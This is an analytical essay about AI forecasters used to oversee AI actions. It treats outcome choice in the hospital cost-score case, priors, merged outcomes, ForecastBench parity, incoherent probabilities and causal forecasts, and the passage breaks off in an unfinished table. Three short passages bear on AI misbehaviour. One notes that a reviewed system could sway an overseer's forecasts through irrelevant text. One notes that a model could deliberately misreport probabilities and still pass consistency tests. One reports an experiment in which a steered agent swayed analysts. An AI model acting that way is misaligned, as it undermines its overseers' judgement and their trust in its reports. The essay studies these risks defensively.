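Some of these choices are harder to trace when they are automated. A psychiatrist who builds a model from brain scans can choose to measure cortical thickness and explain why. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, points out that such explanations are difficult when a neural network constructs its own features. This is a version of the problem that Winsberg and Biddle found in climate models, and more computing power doesn't solve it.

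The probability still depends on the prior as well. Suppose ice forms on 2 of the first 10 nights on a new road. A model that starts by treating every frequency of ice as equally probable gives a 25 per cent chance of ice the next night. A second model, which starts with a prior equivalent to 20 nights of data from roads where ice forms 5 per cent of the time, gives 10 per cent. A user who grits the road when the chance of ice is at least 15 per cent would grit it under the first model but not the second. After 1,000 nights with ice on 200 of them, the models would give 20.1 and 19.7 per cent, and the difference would hardly matter.

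An engineer could choose either prior without having a preference about ice. She might choose the second, for example, because the road resembles others in the area. But she could also choose the first because she dreads accidents, and the resulting probability would look just as objective. Priors matter most where data are scarce. Some estimates of climate sensitivity from ancient climates depend on the chosen prior, as Forster and colleagues note. An overseer forecasting a new kind of catastrophe would have far less evidence than Forster and colleagues had.

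A machine also has to decide when to stop gathering evidence, and even an ideal Bayesian needs to know what is at stake to make that decision. Suppose the current chance of ice is 12 per cent, and more satellite data would change it to either 4 or 20 per cent, with equal probability. The manager of the mountain road grits above 10 per cent, at a cost of 1,000 euros. Without the data, the manager would grit. With the data, the manager could skip gritting if the chance fell to 4 per cent and accept an expected loss of 400 euros, so the average expected cost would be 700 euros. The data are therefore worth up to 300 euros to the manager. The farmer grits only above 50 per cent and wouldn't grit in either case, so the data are worth nothing to the farmer.

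Whether the machine should buy the data for 50 euros depends on which of them it serves. Jeffrey's defenders can fairly say that 12 per cent is an honest probability on the present evidence, and the losses determine only whether to look for more. But when a forecaster is imperfect, the rule for when to stop looking also affects which errors go uncorrected. If an overseer investigates further only when its first estimate of harm is high, it will correct many false alarms but leave most missed dangers undiscovered. Checking a random sample of low estimates would reveal some of them, but people would have to decide how much that checking is worth.

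## A hospital risk score: choosing which outcome to predict

American health systems chose the wrong outcome to predict. They wanted to find the patients who most needed extra care, but they used a commercial algorithm that predicted medical costs. Its predictions were accurate, yet *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that Black patients had to be considerably sicker than white patients to get the same score.

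### An accurate forecast of cost

The algorithm picks patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. This one takes a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, and predicts total medical spending in the next. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified the patient for enrolment, and one above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

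Obermeyer and colleagues compared risk scores with later outcomes, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm was well calibrated for cost in both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The risk score was a poor measure of illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At any given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients.

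Both findings can be true because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, jobs, child care, distrust and discrimination. Any algorithm that predicted costs correctly would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

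To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers first ran a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no forecaster would know in advance, so a better algorithm couldn't be expected to achieve the full increase.

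They then trained three new algorithms in the same way on two-thirds of the data, changing only the outcome to be predicted. The table describes the patients in the remaining third whom each algorithm scored at or above the 97th percentile:

| Predicted outcome | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
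| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the group almost doubles between the first row and the last. A developer looking only at accuracy might still think the choice of outcome unimportant, because all three algorithms predict all three outcomes reasonably well.

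Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, while picking those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9 per cent.

The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the gap using its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a replacement. When they changed the predicted outcome to an index of health and cost, the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, fell by 84 per cent, from 48,772 to 7,758.

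There were reasons to predict cost. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries used cost to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms. An insurer that cared only about spending could defend the choice. The mistake was to treat a forecast of cost as a ranking of patients by medical need.

### Why no loss function could repair the score

Suppose two patients both have a predicted cost of 30,000 dollars, but one is likely to have five chronic conditions next year and the other three. Whatever loss the hospital assigns to that cost, the calculation gives the same result for both patients, because illness isn't one of the predicted outcomes. Moving the threshold doesn't help, since both patients will be on the same side of it.

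Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian could share one probability because they were worried about the same event, live virus in the vaccine. Here the insurer and the doctor are worried about different events, so the doctor needs another forecast.

The hospital could try to correct the old score by adjusting for how ill Black and white patients with each score usually turn out to be. That adjustment would be a new forecast of illness, made with health records that the cost score was not built to predict. It would also be crude, since it would treat every Black patient with a given score as equally ill.

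A simple count of chronic conditions gives kidney failure the same weight as mild high blood pressure, and it misses any undiagnosed illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the neediest patients will benefit most. However, being ill does not guarantee that a patient will benefit from the programme. To check whether a particular patient would benefit, a hospital would need to forecast the patient's health both with and without enrolment.

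### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

Risk researchers had met the same difficulty with a much simpler outcome, death. Fischhoff, in *Risk: A Guide to Controversy*, and Slovic, in *The Risk Game*, both use Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson's coal mining example. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee. Productivity had risen, so each ton required fewer miners.

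Official counts of miners and deaths from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration, in MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, show how this can happen. The last row of the table assumes, for illustration, that the mines produced 400 million tons in both years:

| | 1954 | 1962 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miners | 283,705 | 161,286 |
| Deaths | 396 | 289 |
| Deaths per 1,000 miners | 1.40 | 1.79 |
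| Deaths per million tons | 0.99 | 0.72 |

Deaths fell by 27 per cent, so deaths per ton fell too unless output dropped by more than that. But the number of miners fell by 43 per cent, and the risk to each remaining miner rose by 28 per cent. (The rate moved around a good deal between those years, from 1.88 in 1957 to 1.44 in 1959, so this isn't a steady trend.)

Crouch and Wilson thought deaths per ton was the better measure for a country that needs a certain amount of coal, but that deaths per employee might be more relevant to a labour leader. An overseer that forecast only deaths per ton would approve a new cutting machine that saved lives overall by replacing half the workforce, even if it made the job more dangerous for the remaining miners. A miners' union could not express its objection by changing the loss assigned to each death, because the forecast doesn't include the number of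 miners.

Slovic lists nine ways to express the risk of death, including deaths per facility and loss of life expectancy. Suppose one hazard kills ten people who would each have lived another 10 years, and a second kills four who would each have lived another 60. The first hazard causes more deaths, but the second takes away more years of life, 240 against 100. Simple counts also give the same weight to a sudden death and to one after a long illness, and Fischhoff points out that averages over time don't distinguish a steady toll from a rare catastrophe.

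How analysts group hazards also matters. In Fischhoff's example, lead in the environment may seem worth worrying about even if lead solder in tuna cans does not. An agency that assesses each source of lead separately might find each one too small to act on.

Slovic concludes that there is no such thing as objective risk, and that "defining risk is thus an exercise in power." The coal example supports the second claim better than the first. Both death rates are facts, and the union and the government could agree on them, but they would dispute which rate should decide the matter. If the forecaster gave them the numbers of deaths, miners and tons of coal separately, each side could calculate the rate it cared about.

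### Small worlds and merged outcomes

Every decision model has this problem to some degree. Savage's small worlds simplify a larger world by ignoring some of the differences between possible states of affairs. He gave the example of a man choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his money. Each option is really a gamble, though the model treats it as a definite outcome. How much the man enjoys the convertible depends on whether he gets his holiday somewhere warm, and he may regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill.

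Nobody can list everything, so leaving out distinctions is unavoidable. The danger is that merging two outcomes forces people to give them a single loss. Here is an example with three outcomes, in which a hospital must choose between nurse visits and a new drug for a group of patients:

| | Stays well (loss 0) | Short hospital stay (loss 10) | Permanent disability (loss 100) | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
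| Nurse visits | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 4.8 |
| New drug | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 11 |

The nurse visits are clearly better. Now suppose every permanent disability begins with a hospital admission, and the AI reports only the chance of admission. That chance is 30 per cent with the nurse visits and 20 per cent with the drug. The drug then looks better whatever loss people assign to an admission, as long as they would rather avoid one.

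When all three outcomes are listed separately, the nurse visits are better for anyone who considers permanent disability more than 2.25 times as bad as a short stay, as almost everybody would. By merging those two outcomes, the AI has in effect treated them as equally bad. It has not misstated any probability, but nobody has been asked how bad they consider disability to be.

It might seem that people could give "admission" an average loss. If m stands for the merged outcome, and o₁ and o₂ for its two parts, the correct average is

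$$L(m \mid a) = \frac{P(o_1 \mid a)\,L(o_1) + P(o_2 \mid a)\,L(o_2)}{P(o_1 \mid a) + P(o_2 \mid a)}$$

This average depends on the action a. It is 16 for the nurse visits, where 1 in 15 admissions leads to disability, and 55 for the drug, where half do, so no single number is right for both. Merging the two outcomes is harmless if people consider them equally bad, or if they occur in the same proportion under every action.

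The cost score failed both tests. A low cost can mean that a patient is well, or that the patient is ill and isn't getting treatment. Doctors care about the difference, and the share of low-cost patients who were ill and untreated was different for Black and white patients.

### Whether language models choose the right target

People can make such mistakes for years, and an AI might do better. In August and September 2026, Zhang and Coston tested language models on a related problem (*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, 2026). The problem is that past decisions affect the outcomes in the records, so a model trained on those records may forecast the wrong quantity.

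A worker on a child-welfare hotline decides whether to investigate each report. Suppose that the agency investigated 60 of 100 similar children, and 6 of those 60 were reported again within six months. Of the 40 it did not investigate, 16 were reported again in that time. The recorded rate is 22 per cent, but the worker needs to know the risk if nobody investigates, which is 40 per cent. An agency that investigates above 30 per cent and relies on the recorded rate would stop investigating such children because its own investigations had lowered that rate.

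Write Y for the recorded outcome, Y(0) for what would happen without intervention, X for the facts known about a person and T for whether the person received the intervention (1) or not (0). The right target is then

$$E[Y(0) \mid X] = E[Y \mid X,\, T = 0]$$

A programmer can therefore train the model only on people who didn't receive the intervention. This works if earlier decisions depended on no relevant information beyond X. If the hotline's workers could tell from a caller's voice which children were in most danger, and investigated those cases, those children's true risk without an investigation would be higher than 40 per cent.

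Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a problem, definitions of the variables and ten rows of data, and asked for code to build a predictor. The problems concerned child welfare, health care and job training. Seven versions of the request offered different amounts of help, and each model answered every version 30 times per dataset, for a total of 9,240 responses. Another language model graded the code without running it, and one of the researchers checked samples of the grades. In the main check on the newer models, the researcher's grades matched the model's on whether the code used the right target in 104 of 105 cases.

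The table gives the share of responses with code for the right target:

| Help in the request | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Six tested in August | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Five newer, from September | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| How decisions affect outcomes, and how people will use the forecasts | Six tested in August | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| The same | Five newer, from September | 100% | 99% | 99% |
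| Exact target, assumption and method | All 11 | 99–100% | 100% | 99–100% |

The newer models could evidently write the right code, because they did so almost every time they were given a plain description of the situation. Without that description, they often recognised the problem but didn't solve it. In 57 per cent of their child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code ignored this. Most of those responses warned that the forecasts assumed past screening practices, but an analyst who ran the code without reading the explanation would miss the warning.

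Zhang and Coston suspect the models did best on job training because that dataset is famous in research on cause and effect. The health-care result may look worse than it is, because only about 0.9 per cent of the records came from enrolled patients. Including them would change most forecasts little, though it could matter more for the high-risk patients most likely to enrol.

The health-care test used artificial records based on Obermeyer and colleagues' data, and its correct answer was the expected cost without enrolment. A model could therefore get full marks while repeating the original mistake of using cost to measure need. Zhang and Coston acknowledge this and leave the problem of poor substitutes for the real outcome to later work. Their study shows that current models can adjust a target once somebody has explained the purpose, but not whether they would flag a bad target.

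### Who should draw up the list

The simplest remedy is for people to choose the outcomes. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the normal first step in assessing a risk. Assessors, usually with experts in the field, list the credible outcomes, including ones that have never happened, so they don't overlook rare disasters. Patients and miners could also take part.

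This takes time, and an overseer that checks thousands of actions a day can't convene a panel for each one. People also overlook things. They chose cost for the hospital score, and the rest of the industry saw no problem with it. Fischhoff warns that people can't readily detect omissions in the evidence they receive, and recommends checklists and diagrams of how accidents unfold. Even with a good list, the AI would still have to decide which records to learn from and how to treat past decisions. Judging by Zhang and Coston's results, people should tell it both what to forecast and what the forecast is for.

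Alternatively, the AI could propose a list and people could add to it. This is quicker, and an AI that has read about many past accidents may think of outcomes that a hospital committee would miss. But people may give its suggestions too much weight. In an experiment that Anthropic published in October 2026, 50 analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farmers' cooperative. They had to choose how to measure productivity, and The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* gives the options as yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost. For this and three other choices, the researchers had secretly flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favour.

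The analysts went along with the agent in 86 per cent of all choices, and in 92 per cent of choices about the outcome measure. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts who had already stated a preference changed it 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 per cent when it agreed. Only 15 per cent acknowledged that any of their arguments came from the AI. The researchers had strengthened the agent's preferences, and both options were always reasonable, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary agents lead analysts into error. But it suggests that a person's approval of an AI's list is weak evidence that the list reflects that person's values.

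Adding to a list is safer than choosing between two measures, because no measure has to be dropped. People could write down their own outcomes before seeing the AI's list, and the overseer could then forecast every outcome on either list. The AI would still influence what people consider important, but it couldn't persuade them to drop an outcome they had already listed.

A more ambitious remedy is for the AI to report a finer list than anyone asked for. Users can always merge outcomes later, whereas they can't split one that the AI has already merged. The trouble, as with any long list of consequences, is the number of combinations. Three bands of cost, five levels of illness and 12 yes-or-no entries make 61,440. No hospital has enough patients to check so many probabilities, and no committee will assign so many losses. (Dividing outcomes more finely can also change the probabilities a forecaster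 states, as the next section explains.)

People could assign a loss to each harm and add up the losses, which would require only a few dozen numbers. But the total is only right if each harm is equally bad whatever else happens, and losing one's sight may be much worse for someone who is already deaf. If the AI instead shortens the list to make it readable, it is again choosing the outcomes.

The formula for merged outcomes suggests a compromise in which the AI keeps a short list of outcomes and reports a distinction within one only when the proportions differ between actions. In the hospital example, it would add that 1 in 15 admissions leads to permanent disability with the nurse visits and 1 in 2 with the drug. The AI can detect that difference without a loss function, and people can decide whether it matters. However, an outcome can be divided in endless ways, and the AI would decide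 which of them to examine. It also couldn't examine a distinction that no record contains, such as whether patients felt their doctors listened.

Outsiders can look for some of the omissions if they have data on outcomes that the forecaster was not asked to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap in illness because they had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as costs. Giving researchers that access costs money and sacrifices some privacy, and they can find a mistake this way only after patients have missed out on care.

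## AI forecasters in 2026: accuracy, coherence and forecasts for decisions

Once people have listed the outcomes, the AI has to supply probabilities that are good enough to act on. By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with the best human ones on questions about public events. But this division of labour also requires probabilities that are consistent with one another and that cover each outcome under each available action.

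### Accuracy against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its dataset questions are about data series such as share prices, and its market questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. It splits each question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

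If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41 per cent of the time. For the submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is about 15 per cent. Not finding a difference does not show that there is none. The Institute describes its results as evidence of parity, not of AI superiority.

The human forecasts date from 2024, so the Institute uses a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and revise do better. The company has a commercial interest, but its objection is fair, because parity with individuals in 2024 doesn't establish parity with a good team now. The Institute planned a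 new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

On market questions, an AI can also score well by repeating the market price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compares ForecastBench's 527 entrants with the prices they had received. Among those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median both came close, so people have trouble beating the market too. But an overseer has no market price to use, because nobody runs a market on whether a particular agent's next action will do harm.

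The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest in which people and AIs answer the same questions. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reports. Hundreds of entrants had forecast events such as changes in the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winning developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. But the contest covers only four months, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. In separate Metaculus tests, bots did significantly worse than selected professionals in three of the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, according to figures in *AI forecasting in 2026*.

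A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than 10,000 dollars and take a week, while an AI forecast from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Of the two, only the AI service could keep up with an overseer's workload.

These results justify a good deal of trust in AI forecasts of public events a few months ahead, but they are weaker evidence about forecasts of AI itself. Scott Alexander points out on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it then solved one. Forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little. This works badly when the past is a poor guide, as it would constantly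 be for an overseer of new AI systems.

### Probabilities that contradict one another

A forecaster can be accurate on average and still give answers that can't all be right. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) imagine a system that gives a probability of 0.7 that a claim is supported and 0.6 that it is not. If a program acts whenever a probability passes 0.5, its action depends on the question's wording. They tested Jev, a commercial model whose developer trained it to output probabilities for automated decisions. Across 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, the sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.064. In 32 pairs, both probabilities fell on the same side of 0.5.

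Researchers can measure such contradictions by betting against them. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a bettor can construct one exactly when no probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this test to 15 models. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they showed each model 60 days of the stock's returns. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and they asked for the probability of each event in a separate session.

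In one case the model gave these probabilities:

| Event | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

The first two should add up to the third, but they come to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each of the two narrow ranges, for 0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a unit on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return lands between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a unit on one narrow range and pays out a third on the wide one. If it lands elsewhere, nobody pays anything. Either way, the bettor keeps

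$$\frac{0.8167 - 0.4000 - 0.3833}{3} \approx 0.0111$$

The largest guaranteed profit per unit staked also measures how far the answers are from coherence. Changes of at most 0.0111 (about one percentage point) to each probability would be enough to make all 14 consistent.

Average profits ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.199 means that at least one probability would typically have to move by about 20 percentage points, enough to cross many decision thresholds. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent models were generally more accurate.

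Contradictions increased when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Irrelevant remarks also affected them. For GPT-OSS-120B, the profit rose significantly when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning. It rose most when they expressed optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent, and some irrelevant remarks raised it about tenfold. An overseer reads text that the system under review may have written, so that system might be able to move the overseer's forecasts without providing any relevant information.

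People also give incoherent probabilities. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 a task that a large group of people had already done. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1. It sometimes committed the conjunction fallacy, rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone, but its answers were more consistent overall than the people's.

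### Direct answers and answers in parts

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a kind of consistency that Scientist AI would need, because it is meant to average its forecasts over possible explanations. One question concerns whether an invented textile plant will close. Three newspapers have reported on it, and each is either careful or careless. The model has to judge from past reports which kind each newspaper is. The correct probability that one of them, the *Gazette*, is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the *Gazette* is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability therefore has to be

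$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307$$

This is the law of total probability. Potash asked for each probability in a separate session, then compared the model's direct answer with the one calculated from its other answers. He measured the gap in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50 per cent. For some questions he also tried three wordings to see which gaps persisted.

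| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Parts closer to the truth than the direct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 44% |

The persistent gap gives extra weight to large gaps and comes from a subset of the questions, so it can exceed the average gap. The two best models were off by less than two percentage points on average, which would be good enough for many decisions. All the models did well on questions like the one about the textile plant when the text supplied every number. On chains of linked claims, some models had large gaps even with every number supplied. Haiku's average gap there was 0.38, and it rose to 0.80 when verbal descriptions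 such as "almost always correct" replaced the numbers.

The last column suggests that breaking a forecast into parts is unlikely to improve it. For every model, the direct answer was closer to the truth more often than the sum of the parts. Answers were also no more consistent when one wording of a question led a model to reason for longer. The gap is still useful as a warning, because a user can compute it without knowing the truth, and answers with gaps above 0.5 had two to five times the error of answers with gaps of at most 0.1.

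*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, published in July 2026, tests the same law on populations. The researchers split a population into smaller and smaller groups, asked models about each group, and averaged the answers, weighted by group size. For example, a model might say that 60 per cent of adults support a tax, but that 70 per cent of adults under 50 and 40 per cent of the rest do. If the two groups are the same size, the group answers imply that overall support is 55 per cent, not 60. The study found violations like this across different subjects and leading models.

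In this study, however, the fine-grained answers often came closer to human survey data than the direct ones. The result may differ from Potash's because the models' training data included a great deal about what young or rural people think, whereas Potash's models had to infer from a few records whether an invented newspaper was careful. The benefit of breaking a question down seems to depend on whether the model has more information about the parts than about the whole.

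### How the list of outcomes moves the probabilities

People's probability estimates depend on how they divide up the possible outcomes, even when their information stays the same. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* gives the example of judging how likely it is that Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. Someone who thinks of two possibilities, hottest or not hottest, may start from 1/2, while someone who compares Sunday with each of the other days may start from 1/7.

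In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) call this partition dependence. They suggest that people start by giving every listed outcome the same probability and then don't adjust enough for what they know. In their five studies, knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible.

A simple model shows what this can do to a decision. Suppose a doctor's evidence supports a 10 per cent chance of complications after an operation, but the doctor's answer is three-quarters evidence and one-quarter equal shares. The form that the doctor fills in could list the outcomes in three ways:

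| Outcomes on the form | Stated chance of complications |
| --- | --- |
| Complications, no complications | 20% |
| Four kinds of complication, no complications | 27.5% |
| Complications, four kinds of good recovery | 12.5% |

In the second row, for example, complications fill four of the five places on the list, so they get four-fifths of the equal shares, or 20 percentage points. Adding the 7.5 points from the evidence gives a 27.5 per cent chance of complications. A patient who would refuse the operation if that chance were above 25 per cent would refuse only if the doctor had used this form. The form's author has influenced the choice without changing the evidence or anyone's losses.

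Asking about outcomes separately can also distort a language model's probabilities. When Li and colleagues asked Jev separately about three labels, exactly one of which applied, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. A designer who asks about three harms separately and adds up the probabilities could therefore get a higher total than by asking about them together. Listing the parts within one question often raises people's estimates, but it didn't raise Jev's. These results don't show that language models are drawn towards equal shares.

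Forecasting systems may soon choose the questions as well as forecast the answers. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting start-up Mantic, told The Straits Times that the most advanced models can write their own questions about the future and then assign the probabilities (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). The hospital case showed one reason why the choice of outcomes to list matters. Partition dependence is another, because dividing the possibilities poorly can distort the probabilities even of outcomes that everyone agrees belong on the list.

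### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

The division of labour also assumes that the reported probability reflects what the AI knows. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical diagnoses in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They used four tasks, with 200 patient descriptions each, covering structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever or crying in children. In one session, a model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, given the same facts, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

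If a model's stated probability contains everything relevant, its choice should add no information about the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If 18 of the 40 (45 per cent) and 12 of the 60 (20 per cent) turn out to be ill, the stated 30 per cent is right on average, but the model's choices separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones in a way its probabilities don't. The test works whatever the model's preferences are, as long as they concern only the diagnosis and the patient's condition.

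All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict statistical test, but in most cases the stated probabilities left out little useful information. Knowing a model's action as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of about 5 or 6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5, and by 15 per cent for Llama-4 Scout. The average reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16 per cent. The models' choices generally shifted in the right direction as their stated probabilities rose, and the only clear exception was Llama on the fever task.

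A person who relies on the stated probability would therefore lose some information, but not much with the better models. Yamin and colleagues warn that a sophisticated model could deliberately misreport and still pass these tests. They also withheld a fact about each patient and checked whether the model's probabilities for the possible values of that fact were consistent with its overall answer. The models were usually much less consistent than a statistical model trained on the correct probabilities. Those that did well on the first tests didn't always do well on this one.

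### Forecasts for each possible action

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI start-up, suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing accurate ones. Most tournament questions are about what will happen. Calculating the expected loss of an action requires the probability of each outcome if someone takes that action, and records of past actions can give misleading estimates of those probabilities.

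One of Potash's questions describes 500 batteries. Technicians chose slow charging mostly for batteries from a newer production line, which were better to begin with. The table gives the share that kept more than 80 per cent of their capacity:

| Charging | Older line | Newer line | All batteries charged this way | If all 500 were charged this way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 22 of 108 | 182 of 233 | 59.8% | 52.6% |
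| Fast | 20 of 113 | 31 of 46 | 32.1% | 45.4% |

A conditional forecast gives 59.8 per cent for a battery that we learn had slow charging. A causal forecast gives 52.6 per cent for a battery picked at random if someone imposes slow charging on it. To get the causal figure, take the success rate with slow charging on each line and weight it by that line's share of all 500 batteries:

$$0.442 \times \frac{22}{108} + 0.558 \times \frac{182}{233} \approx 0.526$$

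Slow charging appears to cut the chance of a worn-out battery by about 28 percentage points, but it actually cuts it by about 7. If slow charging costs a tenth as much as a worn-out battery, it is worthwhile under the conditional forecasts but not under the causal ones. Both pairs of forecasts are correct, but only the causal pair shows the effect of slow charging, which the manager needs to know.

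Current models do this calculation well when given the table and told that nothing else affected both the charging and the result. On five such questions, five of Potash's seven models made no notable errors. DeepSeek and GLM each made one, reporting the conditional figure even though their own component figures implied the correct causal one.

Real decisions rarely come with such a table. The Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. They were working on a new benchmark.

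Even a good conditional forecast may not measure a causal effect. If the opposition party tends to win when the economy is already bad, its victory predicts a bad economy without causing one. As a possible solution, Alexander describes asking for forecasts under every combination of the relevant background conditions and then combining the forecasts, as in the battery calculation. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but feasible for an AI. At least one company does something similar, but the method depends on including the right conditions, and no study has shown how well it works.

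Causal forecasts are hard to check because only one of the possible actions is taken. The Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Experiments on people provide another check. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) describes a comparison with 70 American studies in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones but were systematically too large. A health agency could use such forecasts to rank reminder letters and still waste money on the best one. If a letter must raise vaccination by at least 4 percentage points to be worth sending, the agency would send one with a predicted effect of 6 points even if the true effect was 2.

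GPT-4 is an old model, but newer work has found a similar problem. *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (2026) reports that models that reproduce people's survey answers well can still misjudge how an intervention changes those answers. A model's accuracy in predicting what people think is therefore weak evidence that it can predict the effect of an action.

### When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

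Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. An AI that predicts 90 per cent triggers the extra care, and then most of the patients live. An AI that predicts 20 per cent leaves them without extra care, and then most of them die. Every possible forecast is wrong, but some get better scores than others. Using the Brier score, where lower is better:

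| Predicted chance of death | Extra care | Deaths per 100 patients | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
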